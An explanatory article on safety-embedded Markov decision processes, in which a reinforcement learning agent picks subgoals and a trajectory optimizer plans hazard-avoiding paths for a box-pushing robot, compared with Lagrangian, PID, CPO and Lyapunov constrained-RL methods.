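# Safety-embedded Markov decision processes: putting a safe planner inside the reinforcement learning problem

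## How is safety usually added to reinforcement learning, and why is that hard?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The program tries bad actions while it learns, and it may settle on a harmful habit if that habit earns reward. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent both. Most methods let the program command a robot directly and limit the harm that the robot's behaviour may cause. To address problems with this approach, *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed the safety-embedded Markov decision process (SEMDP), in which the program only picks targets and a separate planner finds safe paths to them.

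### The learning problem

Suppose a small robot must push a box across a flat floor to a goal without entering hazard zones. The state at each moment is the positions of the robot, the box, the goal and the hazards, and how fast things are moving. The learner, meaning the reinforcement learning program, reads the state and chooses an action, such as turning or pushing forward. Its rule for choosing is its policy, written π, typically a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The world then moves to a new state and the learner receives a reward, for instance a small positive number whenever the box gets closer to the goal.

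A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

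The learner searches for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards. That sum is unknown in advance, so many algorithms also train a critic, which estimates how much future reward will follow a state or an action. If the critic's estimate for a left turn is higher than the average for the policy's actions in the same state, the algorithm makes left turns more likely there.

Nothing so far mentions hazards. One could subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot enters one, but then somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and a number that works on one floor plan may be far too small on another. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that for many applications it is more convenient to specify the reward and the limit separately. The standard way to do so is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with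 a cost function c and a budget C:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le C$$

For the robot, c could be 1 for every step inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, J_c is then the average number of steps the robot spends in hazard zones per episode, where an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

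### Putting a price on harm

The most popular way to solve a CMDP turns the limit into a price. It replaces the constrained problem with a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-C\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier λ is the weight on breaking the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. Training then repeats a short cycle:

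1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Hold λ fixed and change the policy so as to raise J_r − λJ_c. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this.
3. Compare the measured cost with the budget and set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − C)), where η is a step size.

The penalty for harm rises when the robot exceeds its harm limit, which makes the next policy more careful, and falls when the robot is under the limit.

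*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) recounts earlier proofs that solving the penalized problem can in principle solve the constrained one exactly, and that the multiplier converges to its correct value. The convergence proof requires the policy to adapt much faster than the multiplier, so that the policy has already settled each time the multiplier changes. A neural network that needs millions of steps to learn does not obviously meet that condition.

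### Two routes to the goal

Suppose the robot has only two ways to get the box to the goal. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and ends in a collision with probability 0.2. The slow route earns 6 and never ends in a collision. A collision costs 1, the budget is 0.1, and there is no discounting.

Let p be the probability that the policy takes the fast route. Its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.2p. The budget requires 0.2p ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most one half. The best policy therefore takes each route half the time, earns 8 on average, and collides in one episode in ten.

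With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the slow route is worth 6, so they tie at λ = 20. Below 20, the best choice is the fast route, which has a cost of 0.2, so λ rises. Above 20, the best choice is the slow route, which has zero cost, so λ falls. At exactly 20, the Lagrangian equals 8 for every value of p, so even with the correct penalty the learner has no reason to prefer the even mix to any other.

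A delay in the policy's response makes matters worse. Suppose η = 10, so that λ moves by 1 at each update, and the policy takes five updates to respond to a change in λ. Then λ climbs to 25 before the robot switches to the slow route, and falls to 15 before it switches back. Over a long run, the robot spends half its time on each route and the average cost is exactly 0.1. A chart of that average would look fine, but at any given time the policy is either too risky or too cautious, and training could stop on either one.

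A budget on expected cost permits individual failures, so a learner that solved this CMDP perfectly would still hit something in one episode in ten while staying within the budget. Learning reward and cost together can also be unstable, so the learner may never settle on the policy that the CMDP defines. Better optimization helps with the instability, but the budget would still allow collisions.

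Errors in the cost estimate make the problem harder, because the learner has to estimate the collision rate from experience, usually with a second critic for cost. If it estimates that the fast route collides with probability 0.1, always taking that route appears to fit the budget, but the robot actually collides in one episode in five. If the estimate is 0.4, the robot takes the fast route only a quarter of the time and earns 7 instead of the 8 it could have earned. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in constrained learning generally, where underestimating costs can lead to unsafe policies and overestimating them can lead to timid exploration and poor task performance.

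Achiam and colleagues do without the slowly adjusted price. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), looks at each update for the best policy that is close to the current one and whose predicted cost stays within the budget. A trust region, a cap δ on how far the action probabilities may move on average, defines "close". Started on the slow route with accurate estimates, CPO should shift probability to the fast route in small steps and stop near one half. The prediction comes from data that the old policy collected, so it can be wrong, and the paper proves a limit on how wrong:

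$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\; C+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A_max measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change expected future cost at any single state. Unlike the Lagrangian method, this approach has a guarantee that holds at every update, but the guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the term added to the budget is 1,400 times A_max. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter version that would satisfy the budget at every update, but did not use it because its steps would be too small to be practical. Both versions still control only the average cost over episodes.

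### How steady is constrained training now?

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the swinging as a control problem. The usual update to the Lagrange multiplier adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller, so it reacts late and overshoots. The paper adds a term for the size of the current violation and another for how quickly the cost is changing. This gives a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the standard design in industrial control.

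Spoor and colleagues tested how much this helps by training a simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They used PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the penalty for cost to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The table shows the share of timesteps on which cost exceeded the limit after the learner first reached it.

| Task | Usual update | PID update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
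| Goal1 | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PID update made the multiplier smoother and greatly improved safety on Circle1 and Push1, but it failed outright on Goal1. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of controller settings, with the derivative term at zero, so a better-tuned controller might have done well there too. However, they see the need to retune as a drawback because it moves the stability problem into the choice of settings, and they write that a stable multiplier update "remains an open challenge".

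In the same study, the plain method, which adjusts the safety penalty automatically, matched the best hand-picked fixed penalty on two tasks and beat it on the other two. It did this by increasing reward first and reducing safety violations afterwards. Spoor and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable, since one can deploy the best policy seen during training. That argument is reasonable for a learner in a simulator, where collisions do no harm, but poor for a robot that learns on a real floor.

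*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer controller that estimates disturbances to the safety cost and cancels them during training. It also lowers the cost limit gradually from the current cost to the target, so that the penalty does not jump at the start. On CarPush, where a simulated car pushes a box, the violation rate during training with one learning algorithm (TRPO) was 29% with the new controller, compared with 45% for PID and 55% for the usual update. With another algorithm (TD3) on a racing-car task, the new controller barely helped, with a rate of 71% compared with 73% for PID and 75% for the usual update. The trained policies also still broke the limit. In tests on a simulated swimmer, the new controller's violation rates were 12% and 14%, compared with 38% and 28% for PID.

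Another repair adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, and the two-route example shows why it should help. With ρ = 100, the penalty subtracts (ρ/2)(0.2p − 0.1)² from the total. At λ = 20, the even mix is now the single best policy, where before every mix tied. At λ = 19, the best reply is to take the fast route 55% of the time, where before it was 100%, so a small error in λ now produces a small error in behaviour. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports this effect in training, where the multiplier was steadier and the safety threshold was reached sooner. The penalty also adds little computing time. In that paper's tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe learning, a standard learner took about 10 seconds with or without it.

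Results also depend on the underlying learning algorithm. In *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn under one form of constraint, while the Lagrangian version of SAC, another common algorithm, handled it. Constrained training is steadier than it was in 2020, but the evidence comes mostly from simulators, and no update rule works well in all cases.

### Stricter constraints

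Setting the budget to zero rules out, in theory, the collisions that a positive budget allows, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if collisions have probability zero. But a zero budget makes training harder. With C = 0 the multiplier update becomes λ + ηJ_c, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. A robot that is still exploring will occasionally touch a hazard, and each touch raises the multiplier permanently. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a zero bound may ruin the reward. Yang and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable reward on their pushing tasks at a budget of zero, which they attribute to unstable training. A finite test also cannot confirm that the true cost is zero. A policy that collides in 3% of episodes has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 episodes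 without a collision.

Another approach is to constrain every step. A limit on total cost lets a robot offset a bad moment with many good ones, while a state-wise constraint limits the expected cost of each transition separately. Because a separate constraint for each step would be too many to solve, *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits the highest cost in the episode instead. The learner keeps a running maximum as part of the state and counts only the amount by which each step raises it. If the costs are 0, 1, 0, 3, 2, the increases are 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, which add up to the maximum, 3. Because the maximum is now a sum, a CPO-style update can handle it.

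This helps when a robot lingers in a hazard or hits one thing much harder than the rest, but it helps less with the two routes. The highest cost in an episode there is 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it does not, so the fast route's expected maximum is 0.2, and a limit of 0.1 still allows the same coin toss. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the constraint is satisfied in expectation. A follow-up, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), aims to satisfy it with high probability instead.

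Each state can also have its own Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily violating the safety constraint is penalized there. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on automated driving, the ideal multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite on the boundary of safety, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint. Such a function is hard for a network to learn. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a quadratic penalty to stabilize these networks.

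Lyapunov methods come from control theory, where a Lyapunov function tracks something like the energy left in a system. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses one to split a cost budget for the whole episode into local rules. The method starts with a baseline policy that already meets the budget and builds a Lyapunov function that assigns each state an allowance for future cost. The starting state's allowance may not exceed the budget. A policy qualifies if, at every state, its immediate cost plus the expected allowance at the next state is no more than the current allowance. Any such policy stays within the overall budget, and one can check the rule state by state.

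In the robot example, the baseline is the slow route, and the allowance is 0.1 at the start, 0.2 once the robot has entered the fast route, and 0 on the slow one. The rule at the start is then 0.2p ≤ 0.1, which gives the even mix again. The method can therefore keep the policy within budget during training, whereas a Lagrangian policy is safe only in the limit, but the budget still limits only expected cost. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and the proof that the allowances permit the best policy requires this baseline to be close to it already.

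Later work uses Lyapunov functions in other ways, with mixed results for stability. *LC-SAC* (2026) adds a Lyapunov constraint to SAC for simulated tasks, including quadrotor flight. On three-dimensional tracking, the spread between training runs fell from ±10 to ±7 with one version of the constraint but rose to ±14 with another, over five runs each. Turning the constraint into a reward bonus cut performance on the three-dimensional tasks by more than 90%.

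All of these methods rely on the policy to learn from experience what is dangerous. Zhao and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions, nobody can guarantee hard safety at every step during training, no matter how the constraint is refined. The learner has to enter some hazards to find out that they are hazards. In the box-pushing task, however, the designer often knows roughly where the obstacles are and how the robot moves, and a planner can use that knowledge before the robot has touched anything.

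## What is a safety-embedded Markov decision process?

An SEMDP treats the planner as part of the environment. The learner chooses a subgoal, a target position near the robot. The planner produces a path, and a tracking controller issues the motor commands that move the robot along it. After a few steps, the learner observes the new state and chooses another subgoal. This is still an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the learner, but in this environment a command to drive into a hazard zone takes the robot to the edge of the zone or around it.

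### The definition

Yang and colleagues start from a constrained problem in which the learner issues every motor command itself. The table shows which parts of that problem they keep and which they change.

| Element | Original constrained problem | SEMDP |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | S |
| Actions | motor commands, A | inputs to the planner, A′ |
| Transitions | one motor step, P | one plan and k motor steps, P′ |
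| Reward | r for one step | sum of r over k steps |
| Discount factor | γ | γ |
| Safety | cost c and budget C | no cost term |

The entry for the discount factor comes from the lead author's master's thesis, *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision Making* (Yang, 2023), which leaves γ and the distribution of starting states unchanged.

An action in A′ can be any set of inputs that the planner accepts. In the experiments, each action is a subgoal for the centre of the robot, with coordinates between −2 and 2 relative to the robot's current position.

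Most of the change is in the transition function. Let u_i be the motor command that the tracking controller issues at step i while it follows the planner's path from state s towards subgoal a′. If the planner and the controller involve no randomness, the new transition function is

$$P'(s'\mid s,a')=\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}}\;\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,u_i),\qquad s_0=s,\quad s_k=s'$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways to get from s to s′ in k steps. It uses the robot's physics, P, unchanged. The only difference is that the commands now come from the planner and the controller.

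A safety-embedded Markov decision process drops the cost function and its budget because the planner is supposed to keep the robot safe. If the planner finds a safe path and the controller follows it correctly, every state along the way has zero cost. But either condition can fail. When a planning error takes the robot into a hazard, the reward does not change, so the learner gets no signal to avoid the subgoal that led there.

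Yang places the safety constraint in the modified action space, A′, while the paper's formal definition places it in the transition function. The paper's version is more accurate. A′ doesn't exclude dangerous subgoals, so the learner can choose one in the middle of a hazard zone. The transition function provides the protection by determining what happens after that choice.

### One pass through the training loop

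Suppose the box-pushing robot stands 1 metre from the box, the box is 2 metres from the goal, and a hazard zone lies between the robot and the box. One pass through the training loop goes as follows:

1. The learner reads the state s and draws a subgoal a′ from its policy, say a point 1.2 metres ahead, on the far side of the box.
2. The planner returns a path of 30 waypoints that starts at the robot, bends around the hazard zone and ends as close to the subgoal as the obstacles allow.
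3. The tracking controller follows the path for k = 10 motor steps, and the program adds up the ten rewards.
4. The program reads the new state s′ and stores one record, (s, a′, s′, r′), in a memory of past experience. Here r′ is the summed reward.
5. The learning algorithm, SAC, updates the policy and the critic from the stored records, and the loop starts again.

The planner discards the rest of the path after ten steps, even if the robot has not reached the subgoal. Ten million motor steps of training therefore yield about a million records.

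Yang and colleagues reward the robot for reducing two distances, from the robot to the box and from the box to the goal. Let D be their sum, which is 3.0 metres at the start. If the robot is 0.7 metres from the box after ten steps and the box has not moved, D has fallen to 2.7 and the record holds a reward of 0.3. The detour around the hazard does not affect this total, because each step's reward is the drop in D during that step, so a move away from the box and a move back cancel out. As long as the goal stays in place, the summed reward is D(s) − D(s′).

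The record leaves out the path, the motor commands and the obstacles that the planner steered around, but s′ shows where the box went. The learner needs this information because the planner has no model of pushing. The planner does not treat the box as an obstacle, so a subgoal behind the box sends the robot into it, and the learner finds out how to push by trial and error.

### Which states the learner visits

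The state space S still contains every state in which the robot is inside a hazard zone. But if the planner works and the robot starts somewhere safe, P′ gives those states zero or near-zero probability, so they rarely appear in the learner's records.

The planner avoids some objects that the cost function does not penalize. The simulated floor also contains pillars, which the robot may touch at no cost. Yang and colleagues make the planner avoid them because the robot can get stuck on them. The learner therefore cannot reach some states that the original constraint allowed. The planner does not keep the box away from obstacles, and the box may enter a hazard zone at no cost.

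A planner can also help a learner reach distant states. In *ReLMoGen*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated household robot to choose subgoals for a motion generator, their name for a planner combined with a controller. Over 100 episodes under a random policy, the robot covered a much larger area with random subgoals than with random joint velocities, and it had more contact with objects such as doors. This makes sense because random motor commands largely cancel each other out, while a random subgoal commits the robot to a whole movement.

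The critic learns only from the states in this narrower experience, so its estimates are mostly guesswork if something shoves the robot into a hazard zone. Yang and colleagues leave this case to the planner. Whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, the planner raises the multiplier on its own constraints to the maximum so that the robot leaves quickly. The learner also encounters some unsafe states during training, because the planner then runs with a fixed multiplier and lets some violations through.

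The program also leaves out nine out of ten states along the way, because it stores only the start and end of each block of ten steps. In *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments*, Yamada, Lee and colleagues (2020) recover some of this information for a robot arm. After each planned movement, their program picks random segments of the path and stores each one as if the learner had asked for that movement. An SEMDP learner could probably do something similar, but it would need more care because its movements last a fixed number of steps.

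### How far ahead the learner looks

An SEMDP decision lasts k motor steps, which raises the question of how to discount. The original problem discounts every motor step. Grouping the steps into blocks of k gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma^{k}\big)^{n}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{i}\,r_{nk+i}\right]$$

An SEMDP that matched the original return exactly would therefore discount rewards inside each block and multiply by γ^k from one block to the next. The published training loop stores a plain sum, and the thesis keeps γ unchanged. Taken literally, the SEMDP learner maximizes

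$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}r_{nk+i}\right]$$

Yang and colleagues replan every 10 steps but do not report γ. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, adding up the rewards within a block without discounting them makes little difference. The tenth reward gets a weight of 1 instead of the exact 0.914. The discount factor between blocks matters far more. It should be 0.99^10, or about 0.904, and using 0.99 instead is roughly the same as discounting each motor step by 0.999. The table shows how much a later reward counts under each rule.

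| Motor steps until the reward | Original discounting | 0.99 per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.904 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.605 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.366 |

This can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the robot stands between the box and the goal, so it has to drive around the box before pushing it. Moving away from the box gives a reward of −0.5 now, and pushing gives 1.0 a hundred steps later. Under the original discounting, the detour is worth −0.5 + 0.366 = −0.13, so staying put is better. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, it is worth −0.5 + 0.904 = 0.40, so the robot should go around.

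The longer horizon is probably an advantage here, because Yang and colleagues judge their policies by success rate and total undiscounted reward over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The SEMDP learner also gets this horizon with little added difficulty, since its critic has to connect only 100 decisions over 1,000 motor steps. But the longer horizon complicates comparisons with a method that issues a motor command at every step and also uses γ = 0.99. The two methods then differ in how far ahead they look as well as in how they handle safety, and either difference could explain a better score for the SEMDP.

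### Options and semi-Markov decision processes

The theory for actions that last several steps is older than any of these systems. In a semi-Markov decision process, actions can take different amounts of time, and discounting depends on how much time has passed. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) connected such problems to ordinary MDPs through options. An option consists of the set of states where it may start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. The paper's example is opening a door, which may start wherever there is a door, involves reaching for the knob and turning it, and stops when the door is open.

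Each SEMDP subgoal corresponds to an option. It may start in any state, the planner and the controller choose the motor commands, and it stops after k steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP in which the learner chooses only among a fixed set of options, and runs each one until it stops, is a semi-Markov decision process. They also give the matching learning rule. After an option has run for k steps, the estimate Q of its value changes by

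$$Q(s,o)\leftarrow Q(s,o)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma^{k}\max_{o'}Q(s',o')-Q(s,o)\Big]$$

where o is the option, α is a step size and r is the reward along the way, discounted within the option. This is the exact block formula from above in the form of a learning rule.

When every option lasts the same number of steps k, the factor γ^k is constant and the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP in which each step spans k original steps. This holds in the SEMDP, except when the end of an episode cuts a block short. To recover the original objective, a designer only has to discount rewards within each block and replace γ with γ^k. A designer who prefers a longer horizon can use the SEMDP as published, which is a valid MDP but has a different objective from the original problem.

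Discounting requires more bookkeeping when actions vary in duration. In the system of Yamada and colleagues, a small action moves the arm directly for one step, while a large one calls a planner and may take many steps. They treat this as a semi-Markov problem, discount the reward along the path, and store each movement's duration so that the learner can discount by the actual time elapsed. Xia and colleagues also have movements of varying length, but they add up the rewards within each movement without discounting and apply the same γ to every decision. A subgoal that takes 50 steps to reach therefore discounts later rewards no more than one that takes 5, so discounting gives the learner no reason to finish a movement quickly. The SEMDP avoids this problem because its blocks have a fixed length.

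### When the new problem is still Markov

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the problem is Markov. For an SEMDP, this means that the probabilities of s′ must depend only on s and a′, not on earlier history. The theorem on options shows that the planner and controller can use anything that has happened since the learner chose the current subgoal, but nothing from before.

The original design meets this condition. Yang initializes every optimization with a path on which the robot stays where it is, and the controller goes back to the first waypoint whenever a new plan arrives. A random planner would also be acceptable, as long as the probability of each path depended only on the current state and subgoal.

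Many planners save time by starting their search from the previous path, because the new one is usually similar, but this would break the condition. Suppose a hazard lies straight ahead and the routes to its left and right are equally good. The planner will choose the same side as last time. The same state and subgoal can then lead to different next states, depending on the previous path, which isn't part of the state. Adding it to the state would solve this.

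*APPLR* (Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar setup, in which the learner adjusts the settings of a navigation planner, such as its maximum speed, and the state includes the settings from the previous decision.

The planner and the controller also have to stay fixed while the learner trains, since P′ changes whenever they do. Xia and colleagues point out that two-level systems are often unstable when both levels learn at once. The SEMDP avoids this because its controller is trained first, for a million steps on a floor without obstacles, and then kept fixed.

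P′ changes between training and testing because Yang and colleagues fix the planner's multiplier during training and adjust it at test time. The policy therefore learns in one SEMDP and runs in another. ReLMoGen offers some evidence that a policy can still work after such a change. Xia and colleagues trained with one planner and tested with another, and success on a door-pushing task stayed between 99% and 100%. On a kitchen task, the average number of drawers and cabinets the robot closed fell from 5.25 to between 5.0 and 5.2. The comparison is imperfect because both of those planners look for collision-free paths, whereas the adjusted multiplier makes the SEMDP planner stricter than it was in training. Some subgoals that worked during training may then stop working. Yang and colleagues' test results already include any harm this causes.

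Noisy sensors are a harder case because their readings alone do not form a Markov state. In the simulated tasks, the learner gets approximate obstacle positions from a simulated LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances. Suppose each reading is off by 0.1 metres in either direction. A reading of 1.0 metres could then mean a true distance of 0.9 or 1.1, and the robot's next state depends on which is correct. Earlier readings would help to tell the two apart, so history matters. This situation is usually called a partially observable MDP, which is how Xia and colleagues set up their problem from the start. Yang and colleagues define the SEMDP on true states but train on the noisy readings, so their definition is an idealization, as it is in much of robot learning.

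If the planner builds a map from old readings, its path also depends on errors in that map. The learner would then need access to the map to predict the next state, even if it had a perfect description of the robot, the box and the hazards.

### Where the idea came from

Most of the formal construction appeared in ReLMoGen three years before the SEMDP. Xia and colleagues replaced motor commands with subgoals, defined a new transition function that runs the motion generator's whole sequence of commands, summed the reward along the way and kept the discount factor γ. If the planner finds no path, the robot does nothing for that turn. They wanted to help a robot explore during long tasks. On the door-pushing task, one version of ReLMoGen reached the room behind the door in 97% of attempts on average, while three learners without a planner never reached it.

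ReLMoGen lacked the connection to constrained reinforcement learning. It has no cost function or budget, and an episode ends if any part of the robot other than the gripper hits something. In movements meant to end in contact, the arm follows a collision-free path to its subgoal and then pushes in a straight line without checking for collisions. In the SEMDP, obstacle avoidance stays on even while the robot pushes the box.

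APPLR states most clearly that the planner is part of the environment. Xu and colleagues call the combination of the physical world and the planner a "meta-environment", and their learner chooses new planner settings every two seconds. On 50 simulated courses that it had not trained on, the robot finished in 6% less time on average than with the manufacturer's settings. They argue that the system inherits the planner's safety, but they still reduce the reward when the robot comes close to an obstacle.

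Such a penalty is worth keeping because the settings that the APPLR learner controls include the inflation radius, which determines how much padding the planner adds around obstacles. A learner rewarded only for speed could shrink that padding to take tighter corners. The SEMDP learner can't, because it only chooses where the path should lead, and the designer sets the distance from obstacles. The general definition of A′ as planner inputs allows either arrangement, but Yang and colleagues narrow it when they discuss extensions, describing the inputs as parameters that define the planner's objective. The narrower definition is better, since a learner that can loosen the planner's constraints needs some other incentive for safety.

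An earlier paper, *Safety Embedded Differential Dynamic Programming Using Discrete Barrier States* (2021), uses the words "safety embedded" in a different sense. It adds a variable called a barrier state to the model of a robot's motion, so that a trajectory optimizer accounts for safety as part of the dynamics. The SEMDP instead embeds a planner in the learner's environment.

Yang used the name "Safety-Embedded Markov Decision Process" in the May 2023 thesis, and Yang and colleagues presented the paper at the robotics conference ICRA a year later. They cite ReLMoGen as similar work but do not cite APPLR. Their contribution was to replace a cost constraint with this construction and to test it against constrained learners on tasks where the robot has to touch one object and avoid others.

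The claims about safety became more cautious between the thesis and the paper. The thesis says the planner's paths are guaranteed to be safe if the robot starts at rest in a safe position, and claims zero violations in its tests. The paper reports near-zero violations and concedes that safety is hard to guarantee in practice, even with a safe trajectory optimizer.

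## How does the planner turn a subgoal into a safe path?

The planner in the original SEMDP is a trajectory optimizer, which finds a path by solving a constrained optimization problem. A list of numbers represents the path, and a solver adjusts these numbers to bring the end of the path as near to the subgoal as it can while keeping the whole path away from obstacles.

### The optimization problem

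A path consists of N waypoints, x_1 to x_N, which are positions for the centre of the robot, and a velocity v_i at each waypoint. Yang and colleagues use 30 waypoints. On a flat floor each position and each velocity has two coordinates, so the solver has 120 numbers to choose. The problem is

$$\min_{X,V}\;\|x_N-a'\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_1-s_x\|^2\le\delta_{\text{init}},\quad h_{\text{smooth}}(X,V)\le\delta_{\text{smooth}},\quad \sum_{i,j}h_{\text{cost}}(x_i,x_j^{\text{obs}})\le 0$$

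Here a′ is the subgoal, s_x is the robot's current position, x_j^obs is the position of obstacle j, and the two δ's are constants that set how much slack each constraint has. The objective is the squared distance from the last waypoint to the subgoal. The first constraint makes the path start at the robot.

The second constraint limits how jerky the path may be:

$$h_{\text{smooth}}(X,V)=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left\|\begin{matrix}x_{i+1}-x_i-v_i\,\Delta t\\ v_{i+1}-v_i\end{matrix}\right\|_K^2$$

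The top row measures how far each waypoint is from where the previous velocity would have taken the robot in the time Δt between waypoints. The bottom row measures the change in velocity. K sets how much each kind of error counts. A straight path at constant velocity has no penalty at any speed, and sharper turns have larger penalties. If a robot moving at 1 m/s turns through a right angle and every error has a weight of 1, the penalty is 2 for turning in a single step and about 0.25 for spreading the turn over ten steps.

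This cost comes from an earlier planner, GPMP2. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Process Motion Planning via Probabilistic Inference* (2017) explains that the cost penalizes large accelerations. In the SEMDP it also replaces a model of the robot, because Yang and colleagues assume that the robot can follow any path that is smooth enough. The same formula therefore applies to a car, which cannot move sideways, and to a robot that can. The planning problem fixes the path's starting position but not its initial velocity, so a path may start backwards while the robot is still rolling forwards.

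The obstacle cost depends on d_ij, the distance from waypoint i to obstacle j:

$$h_{\text{cost}}(x_i,x_j^{\text{obs}})=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d_{ij}>\epsilon'\\ (\epsilon'-d_{ij})^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A square is never negative, so the sum can be at most zero only if every term is zero. The third constraint therefore requires every waypoint to be at least ε′ from every obstacle. The task requires a distance of ε, and Yang and colleagues choose ε′ to be at least as large, to leave room for sensing and tracking errors. They set ε′ to 0.5 metres during training.

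The formula treats the robot as a single point, so the margin also has to cover the robot's size. GPMP2 instead represents the robot's body as a set of spheres and computes a cost for each one, which matters more for an arm than for a small robot on wheels. The SEMDP planner checks only the waypoints, not the path between them, but this makes little difference at these distances. If two neighbouring waypoints are 0.2 metres apart and both 0.5 metres from an obstacle, the line between them comes within 0.49 metres of it.

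### Why the path may stop short

Reaching the subgoal is an objective rather than a constraint because the learner can choose a subgoal inside a hazard zone. If the path had to end there, no path would satisfy all the constraints. Instead, the planner minimizes the distance to the subgoal, so it can return a path that ends at the edge of the safety margin.

Yang uses this in the thesis to argue that a safe path nearly always exists. If the robot is at least ε′ from every obstacle, a path with all 30 waypoints at its current position and all velocities at zero satisfies every constraint, whatever the subgoal. This path starts in the right place, is perfectly smooth, and has no waypoint too close to an obstacle. The solver starts from it, so the planner can always fall back on it if it finds nothing better.

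The argument has a gap because a moving robot cannot follow a path that stays in one place. Yang acknowledges this and suggests that the tracking controller could stop the robot at the end of each plan.

### How the solver finds the path

Yang and colleagues solve the problem by dual descent, which is the Lagrangian method from constrained reinforcement learning applied to a path:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{X,V}\;\|x_N-a'\|^2+\lambda_1\big(\|x_1-s_x\|^2-\delta_{\text{init}}\big)+\lambda_2\big(h_{\text{smooth}}-\delta_{\text{smooth}}\big)+\lambda_3\sum_{i,j}h_{\text{cost}}$$

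An inner loop finds the best path for the current multipliers, and an outer loop raises the multiplier on any constraint that the path violates. This is much easier than training a constrained policy because the solver adjusts only 120 numbers instead of a whole neural network. It also calculates the cost of a path from a formula, whereas a constrained learner has to estimate costs from experience.

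For fixed multipliers, the δ's do not affect which path is best, and everything else in the expression is a sum of squares. Such a problem is called nonlinear least squares. Yang and colleagues solve it with the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm from a software library that Pineda, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Theseus*. Let z be the list of 120 numbers, and let r be the list of residuals, which are the quantities to be squared, each multiplied by the square root of its weight. The inner loop then works as follows:

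1. Start with the path that stays in place.
2. Compute r, and the matrix J of how fast each residual changes with each number in z.
3. Solve the linear system (JᵀJ + μI)Δz = Jᵀr for Δz and subtract Δz from z.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path stops improving or the solver reaches its limit, which is 10 rounds during training.

The number μ controls damping. When μ is close to zero, each round moves the solver to the point that would be best if the residuals were exactly linear. When μ is large, the solver takes a short step downhill, which is slower but more reliable where the linear approximation is poor.

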